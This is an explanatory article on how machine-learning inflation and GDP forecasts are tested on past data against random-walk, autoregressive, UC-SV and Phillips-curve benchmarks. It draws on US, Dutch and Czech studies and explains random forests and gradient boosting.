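# Testing machine-learning macroeconomic forecasts against autoregressive and Phillips-curve benchmarks

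## How a forecast is tested on past data

Macroeconomic forecasters predict economy-wide quantities such as inflation, output growth and unemployment. Central banks consider expected inflation a year or two ahead when they set interest rates, and governments plan budgets around expected growth. Most forecasters have relied on short linear equations such as autoregressions, which predict a variable from a weighted sum of its own recent values.

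Machine-learning methods such as neural networks and ensembles of decision trees can use a hundred or more economic series at once and represent nonlinear relationships. Economists have tried neural networks on economic data since the late 1980s. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the early attempts improved little on linear rules and that interest revived only after computing became cheaper.

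To find out whether the newer methods forecast better, economists pick a past date, set aside all later data, make a forecast with each method, and compare the forecasts with what happened. They then repeat this for the next date. Economists usually call this a pseudo-out-of-sample test.

### Targets and data

Inflation, the main target, is the rate of change of a price index, most often the consumer price index (CPI). Quarterly inflation compares one quarter with the quarter before. Year-over-year inflation compares it with the same quarter a year earlier, which smooths out short-lived jumps. *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap* (Goulet Coulombe, 2022) forecasts quarterly inflation one quarter ahead and year-over-year inflation four quarters ahead. Other researchers use monthly changes at an annual rate, so a 0.3% rise in one month counts as roughly 3.6%. Forecast errors for this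 monthly target run to several percentage points even for good methods, and they are not comparable with errors for year-over-year inflation.

The target is normally growth for gross domestic product (GDP) and often the change in the rate for unemployment. Monthly studies use industrial production as a stand-in for output because GDP is quarterly.

The best-known economic theory of inflation is the Phillips curve: the claim that inflation tends to rise when the economy runs above the level of output it can sustain, and to ease when workers and factories stand idle. Modern versions add expected inflation, since firms that expect higher prices raise their own. Goulet Coulombe writes the forecasting version as

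π(t+s) = θ·E(t) + γ·g(t) + ζ·c(t) + error

where π(t+s) is inflation s periods ahead, E is expected inflation, g is the output gap (actual output relative to its sustainable level) and c stands for commodity prices. The coefficients θ, γ and ζ may drift over time. Nobody observes E or g directly, so a forecaster has to choose a survey, a statistical filter or some other proxy for each, and theory gives little help with the choice.

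Much of the research on US data uses two free databases from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. *FRED-QD* (McCracken and Ng, 2021) describes both. FRED-MD holds 128 monthly series that start in January 1959, but no GDP. FRED-QD holds 248 quarterly series, most of them starting in the first quarter of 1959, and includes GDP, consumption, investment and the rest of the national accounts. The bank issues a new edition, or vintage, of FRED-QD on the last business day of each month and keeps the old ones, so researchers can rerun each other's studies on the same data. The bank's download page, *FRED-MD and FRED-QD*, lists FRED-MD vintages back to August 1999 and FRED-QD vintages back to May 2018.

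Each series comes with a suggested transformation, such as a growth rate, that removes its trend. For prices, the default is to difference the logarithm twice, which amounts to modelling changes in inflation. But McCracken and Ng point to studies that forecast inflation better by modelling inflation itself.

The databases contain many series but few quarters. The August 2023 vintage of FRED-QD, used in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (2025), has 245 series and only 258 quarters. Adding series does not lengthen the history, so a researcher who wants another inflation episode like the 1970s has to wait for one or use another country's data. Yet the models are large. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) uses about 600 inputs (two lags of each of 248 series plus 100 time trends) with 252 quarters of data. Goulet Coulombe's inflation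 network has more than two million parameters.

### Why a close fit proves little

With so many inputs and so few dates, a model can match the past almost perfectly without learning anything useful. A linear regression with as many free coefficients as observations can pass through every data point, reproducing the random noise along with the pattern.

Chi and colleagues measured how overfitting affects forecasts of the monthly change in US unemployment. They used neural networks and linear models with 130 predictors, and controlled the models' flexibility with a penalty on large coefficients. Without the penalty, the model fit the estimation sample almost perfectly, but on the test period, which starts in 2000, its median forecasts had an average absolute error about 50% larger than that of always forecasting the historical median. Heavily penalised versions did better than the historical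 median, but only by about 5%, roughly one standard error.

A tight fit can be a warning sign, but not a reliable one. In *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026) forecast CPI inflation, personal income, industrial production and unemployment, starting from a small autoregression and adding predictors until the parameters outnumbered the observations. In all four cases the squared forecast error rose sharply as the number of parameters approached the number of observations, then fell again and levelled off. Every model beyond the peak fits its estimation sample exactly, so the fit cannot be used to distinguish the bad models near the peak from the better ones further out.

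Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, also need to be judged by their errors on periods outside the estimation sample. Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *To Bag is to Prune*, notes that a forest typically has an extremely high R² (the share of variation a model accounts for) on the data used to build it and a much lower one on new data. Such a gap indicates a problem for many methods, but it is normal for a forest, whose R² on new data is often as high as any competing method achieves.

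### The replay, step by step

The forecast origin is the latest date from which a forecast may use data. The horizon, h, is the number of months or quarters from the origin to the period being forecast. A forecast of January 1981 inflation that uses data up to January 1980 has a horizon of 12 months.

The test then runs as a loop:

1. Choose the first origin, late enough to leave a reasonable estimation sample before it. Chi and colleagues start in January 1980 with data from 1960.
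2. Fit the model on data up to the origin. At a horizon of 12 months and an origin of December 2014, the last usable training example pairs the predictors for December 2013 with the outcome for December 2014. Any later pair has an outcome that still lies in the future.
3. Forecast the value h periods after the origin, and store it.
4. Move the origin forward by one period, add the new observation, fit again if the schedule calls for it, and forecast again.
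5. Stop when the data run out. Subtract each forecast from the actual value and keep the errors.

The benchmark makes its forecasts by the same procedure and from the same dates as the machine-learning model, because a method that skips the hard dates would look more accurate than it is. Longer horizons leave fewer forecasts to score. In *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, Chen and Wang (2026) test forecasts of US inflation, industrial production and interest rates made from December 2019 onwards, with the last outcome in December 2024. That gives 60 forecasts at one month ahead and 49 at twelve months ahead.

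Flexible models have settings that the researcher must choose before fitting, such as the strength of the penalty or the number of layers in a network. A researcher who tries thousands of combinations and reports the errors of the best one has used the outcomes to choose the model. To avoid this, Chi and colleagues choose the settings by running the forecasting loop over 1980–1999, then keep them fixed and test the model on its errors from 2000 onwards. They still update the model's ordinary parameters every month.

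The name includes "pseudo" because the test usually relies on data that forecasters did not have at the time. Statistical agencies revise their figures, and most studies use the latest version for every forecast origin. Chen and Wang, for example, used data downloaded in November 2026 throughout. A forecaster working in December 2019 would have had somewhat different numbers, and some figures for the most recent months would not yet have been published.

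### Forecasting several steps ahead

Economists can forecast more than one period ahead in two ways. An iterated forecast applies a one-period equation repeatedly. If the estimated autoregression for quarterly inflation is y(t+1) = 0.5 + 0.8·y(t) and inflation is now 4%, the forecast for next quarter is 0.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.7%. Putting 3.7 back into the equation gives 3.46% for the quarter after. A direct forecast uses a separate equation for each horizon. To forecast two quarters ahead, the economist regresses inflation on its value two quarters earlier.

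An iterated forecast makes better use of the data if the one-step equation is right. If the equation is wrong, for instance because it omits lags that matter, the mistake carries into every later step, and a direct equation is safer, though its coefficients are estimated less precisely. Theorists tended to favour the direct method because they thought a short autoregression was rarely exactly right.

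Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, compared the two methods on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, at horizons from 3 to 24 months. Iterated forecasts usually had smaller errors, and their advantage grew with the horizon. The exceptions were prices, wages and money, a group that includes inflation. With four lags and a 12-month horizon, direct forecasts of those series had a mean squared error 13% lower on average. With twelve lags the difference disappeared, so the iterated forecasts had done worse mainly because four lags were too few. A later paper, *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, also finds that neither method is better in general, because the ranking depends on the sample size, the horizon, the process behind the data and how the forecaster picks the lags.

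The old rule of thumb is even less reliable for neural networks. Green, Day and colleagues (2025) show in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* that feeding a nonlinear equation's output back into it creates new terms, such as squares and products of past values, that a direct equation of the same form lacks. Iteration can therefore make a model more flexible. In their experiment with very small networks on a public dataset of electricity-transformer readings, the iterated version had lower average error two steps ahead, but its results varied more between training runs. Because the experiment used one non-economic dataset and a short horizon, it is weak evidence about forecasts of inflation a year ahead.

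Studies with large panels tend to use direct forecasts, because iterating a model with 248 predictors would require forecasting all 248 at every intermediate step.

### Scoring the errors

The standard score is the root mean squared error (RMSE). With n forecast errors e₁ to eₙ,

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

Relative RMSE divides the model's RMSE by the benchmark's. Below 1, the model is more accurate; above 1, the benchmark is.

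Suppose a model's errors over three quarters are 1, −1 and 2 percentage points, and the benchmark's are 2, 1 and 2. The model's squared errors average 2, so its RMSE is 1.41. The benchmark's average 3, so its RMSE is 1.73. The relative RMSE is 1.41 / 1.73 = 0.82, an improvement of 18%. Some authors, including Marcellino and colleagues, report the ratio of mean squared errors without taking the root. In this example that ratio is 0.67, which makes the improvement look much larger even though the forecasts are the same.

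Squaring gives large errors extra weight. The model's single 2-point error contributes four of the six units in its total, so a few bad quarters can decide a comparison that covers many years.

A method can also do worse than another on average but better for some variables and horizons. Chen and Wang compared LASSO, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero, with two transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. Their benchmark was the random walk, which forecasts no change from the latest value. One of the transformers, which takes in past data in 12-month blocks, had a lower RMSE than LASSO for inflation at one, three and six months ahead, but did much worse on interest rates. Its relative RMSE averaged 0.987 over all three variables and four horizons, against 0.795 for LASSO.

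### Choices that can change the result

Chen and Wang also scored the same forecasts again without the 2020 outcomes. The 12-month-block transformer went from 0.987 to 1.052, that is, from slightly better than the random walk to slightly worse, with no change to the model at all. Several other decisions in the design of a test can have effects of this kind:

- The benchmark. Beating a random walk is a different achievement from beating a well-chosen autoregression or a survey of professional forecasters.
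- The information on each side. A network with 248 series may win against a regression with one because of the series.
- The estimation window, which can keep all past data (an expanding window) or drop the oldest as it moves (a rolling window).
- The schedule. In *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, the neural networks get new parameters every two years and the other models every quarter.
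- The data vintage: figures as first published, or as later revised.
- The periods left out. The same exercise reports results up to the end of 2022 and, separately, up to the end of 2019, before the pandemic.
- The significance test. The most common is the Diebold–Mariano test, which asks whether the average difference between two methods' losses is distinguishable from zero.

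## The benchmarks: autoregressions, naive rules, Phillips curves and professional forecasts

The same machine-learning forecast can look excellent against one benchmark and ordinary against another. Economists who study inflation mostly compare new methods with naive rules that need no estimation, autoregressions and other models based on inflation's own past, Phillips curves that add a measure of economic slack, and forecasts that professionals published at the time.

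In the formulas below, π(t) is inflation in quarter t at an annual rate, f(t+h) is the forecast made in quarter t for quarter t+h, and e is an error.

### Naive rules

The random walk repeats the latest reading:

f(t+h) = π(t)

The one-year mean averages the last four quarters:

f(t+h) = [π(t) + π(t−1) + π(t−2) + π(t−3)] / 4

The ten-year mean does the same over 40 quarters:

f(t+h) = [π(t) + π(t−1) + … + π(t−39)] / 40

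Suppose inflation was 2% in every quarter for nine years, then 2%, 3%, 2% and 5% in the next four quarters. At every horizon, the random walk forecasts 5%, the one-year mean 3% and the ten-year mean 2.1%. The forecasts differ because a rule that averages over fewer quarters carries more of the latest jump forward.

The naive rules have no coefficients to estimate, so they cannot overfit. The random walk does well when shocks to inflation last, as they did in the 1970s. The ten-year mean does well at horizons of a year or more when a central bank holds inflation near a target, because most surprises then fade before the date being forecast. The mean does badly when the level of inflation shifts. In June 2022, for example, US consumer prices were about 9% higher than a year before, while inflation over the preceding ten years had averaged less than 3%.

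Economists usually trace the one-year mean to Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian's *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (2001). Averaging four quarters of inflation removes much of the noise in a single reading, but the forecast still adjusts within a year when inflation rises or falls.

Atkeson and Ohanian's rule is also called a random walk. The average of the last four quarterly rates is almost exactly the latest year-over-year rate, so the rule amounts to assuming that year-over-year inflation won't change. Berben, Rasiawan and de Winter (2025), in *Forecasting Dutch inflation using machine learning methods*, list it as a random walk, but they also use a different one, which assumes that prices will keep rising each month at the latest month's pace. The two forecasts can differ widely. After a single month in which prices rose 0.6%, the monthly version projects inflation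 of more than 7% a year. Anyone who claims to have beaten the random walk therefore needs to specify which version they used.

### Autoregressions

An AR(1) uses the latest value, and an AR(4) uses the last four:

π(t+h) = c + φ·π(t) + e(t+h)

π(t+h) = c + φ₁·π(t) + φ₂·π(t−1) + φ₃·π(t−2) + φ₄·π(t−3) + e(t+h)

Two of the naive rules are autoregressions with coefficients fixed in advance. The random walk is an AR(1) with c = 0 and φ = 1. The one-year mean is an AR(4) with no constant and a weight of 0.25 on each lag. When the coefficients are estimated instead, past data determine how quickly inflation returns to normal. With the coefficients from the earlier iterated-forecast example (c = 0.5 and φ = 0.8), an inflation reading of 5% gives a forecast of 3.5% for the quarter a year ahead, and at longer horizons the forecast approaches 0.5 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.5%.

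Autoregressions are hard to beat because past inflation already reflects much of the information in other series. If higher oil prices have raised inflation, the latest inflation figure includes part of the effect. An AR(4) on quarterly data can also pick up a seasonal pattern that the statistical agency's adjustment missed, because its last lag is from the same season as the quarter being forecast.

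The weak point of an autoregression for inflation is its long-run mean. If the estimation data include the 1970s, the mean is well above what central banks have aimed for since the 1990s, and the forecasts keep drifting up towards it. Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright compared a large set of methods in *Forecasting Inflation* (2013) and concluded that "extremely simple" forecasts were close to the best available, provided they allowed for slow changes in the local mean of inflation and started from a good estimate of the current quarter.

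### A trend that moves at a changing speed

James Stock and Mark Watson built the changing mean into the model itself in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (2007). Their unobserved-components model with stochastic volatility, or UC-SV, splits inflation into a trend τ and a temporary part η:

π(t) = τ(t) + η(t)

τ(t) = τ(t−1) + ε(t)

A shock to η is gone by the next quarter, while a shock to ε moves the trend for good. The typical size of each kind of shock also changes over time, because the logarithm of each variance follows its own random walk:

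ln σ²η(t) = ln σ²η(t−1) + ν₁(t)

ln σ²ε(t) = ln σ²ε(t−1) + ν₂(t)

The forecast for every horizon is the current estimate of the trend. If the two variances are constant, that estimate is an average of past inflation with weights that shrink at a steady rate:

f(t+h) = (1 − θ)·[π(t) + θ·π(t−1) + θ²·π(t−2) + …]

θ lies between 0 and 1. It is near 0 when trend shocks dominate and near 1 when temporary shocks do. In the example above, θ = 0.3 gives a forecast of 4.2%, not far from the random walk, and θ = 0.7 gives 3.0%, the same as the one-year mean. Economists often write this constant-variance version as a model of the change in inflation, π(t) − π(t−1) = a(t) − θ·a(t−1), where a is a shock. They call it an IMA(1,1), or a first-order moving average, MA(1), of the changes.

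UC-SV is a demanding benchmark because it can behave like a random walk in one decade and like a long average in another, without the forecaster having to choose between them. Stock and Watson found that large trend shocks drove US inflation in the 1970s and early 1980s, and that temporary shocks accounted for most of its movement afterwards. Forecast errors became smaller after the mid-1980s, but so did the improvement that any model could offer over a naive rule. The change in shocks also explains much of the one-year mean's success in the later period, when averaging about a year of past inflation was close to the best way to use it.

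### Phillips-curve regressions

The economist A. W. Phillips reported in 1958 that British wages had grown faster when unemployment was low, using data for 1861 to 1957. The modern forecasting equation takes an autoregression and adds a gap:

π(t+h) = c + φ₁·π(t) + … + φₚ·π(t−p+1) + γ·g(t) + e(t+h)

Here g(t) is the output gap, or else the unemployment gap (the unemployment rate minus the rate at which inflation would hold steady, which economists call the NAIRU). γ should be positive for the output gap and negative for the unemployment gap. A fuller version adds expected inflation from a survey, E(t), and the change in the oil price, o(t):

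π(t+h) = c + φ₁·π(t) + … + φₚ·π(t−p+1) + γ·g(t) + κ·E(t) + δ·o(t) + e(t+h)

Both equations reduce to the autoregression when γ, κ and δ are zero, so the Phillips curve always fits the estimation data at least as well. It can do worse in a forecasting test because its extra coefficients are estimated with error and the gap itself is an estimate. Survey expectations tend to help most, since they adjust the long-run mean that a plain autoregression gets wrong.

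The relationship also seems to change. Joshua Chan, Gary Koop and Simon Potter (2016) allow for this in *A Bounded Model of Time Variation in Trend Inflation, NAIRU and the Phillips Curve*. The core of their model is

π(t) − τ(t) = ρ(t)·[π(t−1) − τ(t−1)] + λ(t)·[u(t) − u*(t)] + e(t)

where u is unemployment and u* is the NAIRU. Trend inflation τ, the NAIRU, the persistence ρ and the slope λ all drift like random walks, but only inside fixed limits. Persistence has to stay between 0 and 1, for example, and the slope between −1 and 0. Without limits, a few strange quarters can push the estimated trend or slope to a value that no economist would believe, and every later forecast starts from there. Chan, Koop and Potter found that their bounded model forecast better than many alternatives, including the same model without the bounds. Of the Phillips curves described here it is probably the hardest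 for a neural network to beat, since it already allows for much of the change over time that researchers hope a flexible method will pick up.

### How Phillips curves have done in forecasting tests

In the late 1990s the evidence for Phillips-curve forecasts looked good. In a 1999 study, Stock and Watson tried nearly 200 predictors of US inflation and did best with a composite of many indicators of economic activity. They interpreted the Phillips curve broadly, treating unemployment as one such indicator.

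Atkeson and Ohanian tested inflation forecasts for the fifteen years to 1999 against a naive rule, which assumes that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. They tested a textbook Phillips curve with the unemployment rate, models like Stock and Watson's, and the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts. None was more accurate than the naive rule. The models also did no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall. The main reservation is that inflation moved little in those years and slack was rarely extreme, so the Phillips curve had few chances to be useful.

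In *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts* (2008), Stock and Watson reran the earlier literature's methods on one dataset with one procedure. Forecasts that used an activity variable beat other multivariate forecasts, but they beat a good univariate benchmark, which uses only inflation's own history, in some periods and not in others. They tended to beat it when unemployment was roughly 1.5 percentage points or more above or below the NAIRU. The Phillips curve can therefore be a harder benchmark to beat in a test period that includes a deep recession than in one that doesn't.

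Faust and Wright's comparison gave a similar result. According to *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (Bargman, Medda and Sharma, 2026), it covered 17 broad types of model, and only judgemental forecasts reliably beat a univariate benchmark. These came from the Federal Reserve staff and two surveys of professional economists. Even the surveys cut the naive forecast's RMSE by less than 20% at horizons from the current quarter to a year ahead. The paper also cites an earlier comparison by Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007), in which surveys were again best and Phillips curves did not reliably improve on a small univariate model or even a random walk.

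For the euro area, Marta Bańbura and Elena Bobeica of the European Central Bank reached a more favourable conclusion in *Does the Phillips Curve Help to Forecast Euro Area Inflation?* They found that it does help, but that choosing the right version is not trivial. Most simple Phillips curves stopped forecasting accurately at some point in their sample, and versions that allowed for a slowly moving inflation trend held up better. This fits the US evidence fairly well, in that the gap improves forecasts, but by less than getting the trend right.

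### 3,968 Phillips curves at once

Reporting only the best of many Phillips curves has the same problem as tuning a network on the test period. Bargman and colleagues avoided it by reporting the whole distribution of results from 3,968 specifications, discarding none for poor performance. They built the specifications by combining measures of activity or slack, such as the output gap, unemployment gap, capacity utilisation and wage growth, with every possible subset of a list of control variables, such as expected inflation, oil prices, financial conditions and the interest rate.

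The quarterly data run from early 1983 to early 2025. The target is US core PCE inflation, the rise in consumer spending prices excluding food and energy, forecast one to eight quarters ahead. The first forecasts date from 1999, though the larger specifications start later because they need more data.

For each specification the researchers compared ordinary Phillips-curve regressions with a version of their own. It assumes that all the predictors are imperfect readings of a single unobserved quantity, aggregate price pressure:

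π̃(t) = c + β₁·x̃(t−1) + … + β_F·x̃(t−F) + e(t)

x̃(t) = ω₁·x₁(t) + … + ωₙ·xₙ(t) + r(t)

Here π̃ is the change in quarterly inflation, x₁ to xₙ are the observed predictors, ω holds their weights and r is a measurement error. Each predictor gets its own weight, but they all share the same lag pattern β. With three predictors and eight lags, the latent-variable version therefore has 12 coefficients, compared with 25 in an ordinary regression. To estimate the model, the researchers hold ω fixed and solve for β by least squares, then hold β fixed and solve for ω, and repeat until neither changes.

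Among the Phillips curves, the ordinary regressions did best one and two quarters ahead, and the latent-variable version clearly did best six to eight quarters ahead. Bargman and colleagues also compared them with seven univariate benchmarks: a weighted average of past values, autoregressions with one to four lags, an MA(1) and an ARMA(1,1). The MA(1) was the best method overall one quarter ahead. The table shows how many of the 3,968 specifications beat all seven univariate models at the longer horizons.

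| Quarters ahead | Ordinary Phillips curve | Latent-variable Phillips curve |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 12% |
| 7 | 0% | 27% |
| 8 | 4% | 45% |

The new model clearly outperforms ordinary Phillips curves two years ahead, but it still loses to simple models of inflation's own past more often than it beats them.

The winning margins were also small. Adding a moving-average error term to the Phillips curves made them more competitive at short horizons, and about a third then beat every univariate model one quarter ahead. Yet no specification improved on the MA(1) significantly at the 5% level, and at any given horizon no more than about 3% did so even at the 25% level. These results come from an F-test, which treats the two models' errors as independent. Both models' errors reflect the same unexpected shocks, so the test is probably too strict, and its result is weak evidence that no gain exists.

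The best specification at each horizon, chosen with hindsight, cuts mean squared error by 10% to 21%, or RMSE by about 5% to 11%. These specifications all did reasonably well during the inflation surge of 2021–2023, but their record in other years was uneven. For headline PCE inflation, which includes food and energy, the latent-variable models beat every univariate benchmark less often, in 18% of cases at seven quarters and 21% at eight.

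The target is the change in inflation from one quarter to the next, which limits how far these results apply to a central bank's usual problem. Beyond the first quarter, the MA(1) forecast of that change is essentially its past average, which is close to zero. The comparison therefore measures how well the models predict whether inflation will rise or fall in a single quarter up to two years away, and most of that movement is noise. An equation that predicts average inflation over two years might do better or worse than this one.

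### The same forecasts against two benchmarks

Berben and colleagues show the effect of the benchmark more directly, by scoring the same machine-learning forecasts of Dutch inflation against both a simple rule and the central bank's official forecast. They forecast year-over-year inflation for 2010 to 2023 from 129 monthly series, using methods that included random forests, boosted trees, factor models (which condense many series into a few) and ridge regression (a linear regression whose penalty shrinks all coefficients towards zero).

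For the simple benchmark, they considered random walks with and without a constant, and autoregressions with up to four lags. Each had one version that forecasts the yearly rate directly and another that adds up monthly forecasts. They used a monthly random walk with a constant throughout because it had the lowest RMSE in 23 of the 48 combinations of inflation measure and horizon, more than any other rule. Another simple rule did better in the other 25, so any gain over the chosen benchmark there overstates the gain over the best simple rule.

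The machine-learning models had trouble beating this benchmark at short horizons but did better at longer ones, reducing RMSE by up to 48%. In Faust and Wright's comparison, surveys improved on the benchmark by less than 20%. The larger gain may be partly due to the benchmark used here, which projects one month's price change over the whole year ahead. The best method was ridge regression on monthly changes. Berben and colleagues note in the later version of the paper that the gap between good and bad models widened once the test included the pandemic years. The interquartile range of the models' relative errors was 3.3 times as large as before the pandemic.

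The official benchmark came from De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, which forecasts inflation one to ten months ahead every February, May, August and November. Its staff informally average the results of linear models for the main components of the price index and separate time-series models for more than 200 individual price categories. They then add the effect of announced tax changes and sometimes adjust the outcome by judgement. To keep the comparison fair, Berben and colleagues scored the machine-learning models only on forecasts from the same four months. The table gives the results for the whole period.

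| Inflation measure | Against the monthly random walk with a constant | Against the central bank's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | No model consistently better | No model consistently better; the bank often clearly ahead at 1–2 months |
| Core (excluding food and energy) | Ridge regression better at all 12 horizons | No model meaningfully better |
| Services | Ridge regression better at all 12 horizons | No model meaningfully better |
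| Industrial goods excluding energy | Ridge regression better at 7 or more horizons | Two tree-based models better at one or more horizons |

For core and services inflation, the same ridge forecasts succeed in one column and add nothing in the other. The researchers suggest that part of the staff's lead comes from information rather than method, since no model had announced taxes and levies as an input.

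Industrial goods were also the exception before the pandemic. From 2010 to 2019, several ridge regressions matched or beat the staff forecasts at every horizon, but for this measure the simple random walk also matched them at every horizon and beat them at five months. Professional forecasts are harder to beat on average, but not in every case.

### A live test on Czech GDP

The Dutch comparison was run on past data, but the Czech National Bank has run a contest in real time since 2023. Its governor described the outcome in *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*, a lecture at Kyoto University. The contest is to forecast GDP growth in the current quarter before the official figure comes out, which economists call a nowcast.

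*Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares a random forest with the bank's economists. The forest consisted of 1,000 simple models, each built from a random part of the data, and ran without human intervention. The economists combined all of the bank's models with their own judgement. Both had the same data, including weekly electricity use and truck traffic, and made their forecasts on the same day. The economists' average error was 0.21 percentage points and the forest's was 0.22.

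A live contest removes the risk that later data leak into a forecast, which a replay can never rule out completely. But just over three years of quarterly growth gives at most about fifteen forecasts, and a gap of 0.01 points over so few quarters could easily reverse next year. The staff may also have drawn on the forest if the bank's models included it, in which case the two forecasts were never fully separate. The figures are consistent with the governor's claim that one model is now as good as the whole staff process, but also with a modest lead for either side.

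Nowcasting is also a different task from predicting inflation a year ahead. Electricity use and truck traffic reflect activity in the quarter the bank is estimating, so a method that can combine dozens of such signals has plenty of relevant data. No comparable signal exists four quarters ahead, and at that horizon the one-year mean and the UC-SV trend are much closer to the best forecasts anyone has produced.

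## Random forests and boosted trees as forecasters

Random forests and boosted trees combine many regression trees. A forest grows large trees separately and averages their forecasts, while boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to reduce the remaining errors. The way a single tree works explains much of their performance against autoregressions.

### A single tree

A regression tree sorts past quarters into groups and forecasts the average outcome of the group to which the current quarter belongs. To grow one for inflation, the algorithm tries every predictor and every cut-off value, and keeps the pair that leaves the smallest total squared error:

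Σ over the left group of [π(t+h) − m_L]² + Σ over the right group of [π(t+h) − m_R]²

Here m_L and m_R are the average outcomes in the two groups. The first cut might separate quarters with unemployment above 6% from the rest. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group, perhaps with another predictor, until the groups reach a minimum size. It never goes back to change an earlier cut, because a search over all possible trees would take far too long. With K final groups, the forecast is

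f(t+h) = c₁·I₁(x) + c₂·I₂(x) + … + c_K·I_K(x)

where x is the current data, I_k is 1 if x falls in group k and 0 otherwise, and c_k is that group's average outcome.

A tree can therefore represent a relationship such as "low unemployment raises inflation only when inflation is already above 3%" without the researcher specifying it in advance. It is much worse at representing straight lines. Suppose next quarter's inflation always equals 0.5 + 0.8 times this quarter's, as in the AR(1) from the earlier examples, and the data cover eight quarters with inflation from 1% to 8%.

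| Inflation now (%) | Inflation next quarter | Tree with two groups | Tree with four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 (a new quarter) | 8.5 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The best first cut falls between 4% and 5% and reduces the total squared error from 26.9 to 6.4. Two more cuts reduce it to 1.3. The tree needs seven cuts to match all eight quarters exactly, which leaves one quarter in each group. An autoregression matches them with two coefficients. Real data also contain noise, and a tree with one quarter in each group reproduces all of it.

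In the new quarter, inflation is 10%, higher than in any past quarter. The AR(1) forecasts 8.5%. No tree grown on these data can forecast more than 6.9%, the highest outcome in the sample, because a tree's forecast is an average of sample outcomes. Including the 1970s in the sample raises this ceiling but doesn't remove it. The tree can instead forecast the change in inflation, but the ceiling then applies to the change.

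### Averaging many trees: the random forest

A large tree fits its sample closely, but a few different observations can change its cuts and its forecasts. A random forest reduces this instability by averaging:

1. Draw a random sample of past periods, with replacement. For economic series, researchers usually draw blocks of consecutive periods, since neighbouring months resemble each other.
2. Grow a large tree on that sample. At each cut, consider only a random subset of the predictors, often a third of them.
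3. Repeat several hundred times and average the forecasts.

If each tree's forecast has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. The random choice of predictors at each cut lowers ρ, and so shrinks the first term too.

Because the trees split the data at different points, their average is smoother than any single tree and follows a straight line better. The average still can't exceed the highest outcome in the data. In the example, it would be below even 6.9%, because about a third of the random samples would omit the quarter with that outcome, and trees grown on those samples could not forecast more than 6.1%.

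### Adding small trees: gradient boosting

Boosting starts from a simple forecast, such as the average outcome. It then repeatedly fits a small tree to the current errors and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the forecast. This fraction is called the learning rate.

In the example, boosting starts from the average outcome, 4.1%. The best one-cut tree separates the four low-inflation quarters, where the errors average −1.6, from the four high-inflation quarters, where they average +1.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the forecasts become 3.3% and 4.9%. A second one-cut tree, fitted to the new errors, cuts between 3% and 4%, and the forecasts become 2.7%, 3.7% and 5.3%. Hundreds of such steps would approximate the line as a staircase. The staircase is flat beyond the outermost cuts, so boosted trees have essentially the same trouble with unprecedented values as forests.

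Boosting can overfit if it runs too long, because the later trees start to fit noise. Researchers usually choose the number of steps by checking the error on held-out data. They also choose a learning rate and a tree size, which gives boosting more settings to tune than a forest has. XGBoost and LightGBM are the most widely used programs for boosting.

### The random forest's win on US inflation, 1990–2015

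The best-known result in favour of trees comes from Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (2019, published in a journal in 2021). They forecast monthly US CPI inflation from January 1990 to December 2015, one to twelve months ahead, with rolling windows of roughly 30 years for the 1990s and 40 years afterwards. The 508 predictors were four lags each of 122 FRED-MD series, four factors computed from those series, and inflation itself. Each forest had 500 trees with at least five observations in every leaf.

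The table gives the RMSE relative to a random walk, using the monthly version for single-month forecasts and Atkeson and Ohanian's rule for forecasts of inflation over the whole coming year.

| Method | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Whole coming year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
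| Autoregression | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.22 |
| UC-SV | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The random walk is a weak benchmark for single months. The forest's error was about 7% lower than the autoregression's at one month and 9% lower at twelve. Its lead is more impressive for forecasts of the whole coming year, where its error was 15% lower than UC-SV's and 23% lower than the Atkeson–Ohanian rule's. The autoregression did worse than the rule over that horizon.

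Ridge regression, a linear method, comes within 0.03 of the forest at every single-month horizon, so much of the gain over the benchmarks came from the wider data. To separate the choice of variables from the nonlinearity, Medeiros and colleagues built two hybrids. One was a linear regression on the variables the trees had split on. The other was a forest grown on variables chosen by adaptive LASSO, a version of the LASSO described earlier. Both were at least competitive at short horizons. At longer horizons the full forest usually had the lower error, which suggests that nonlinearity helps there. For the whole coming year, for example, the linear hybrid had a relative RMSE of 0.94.

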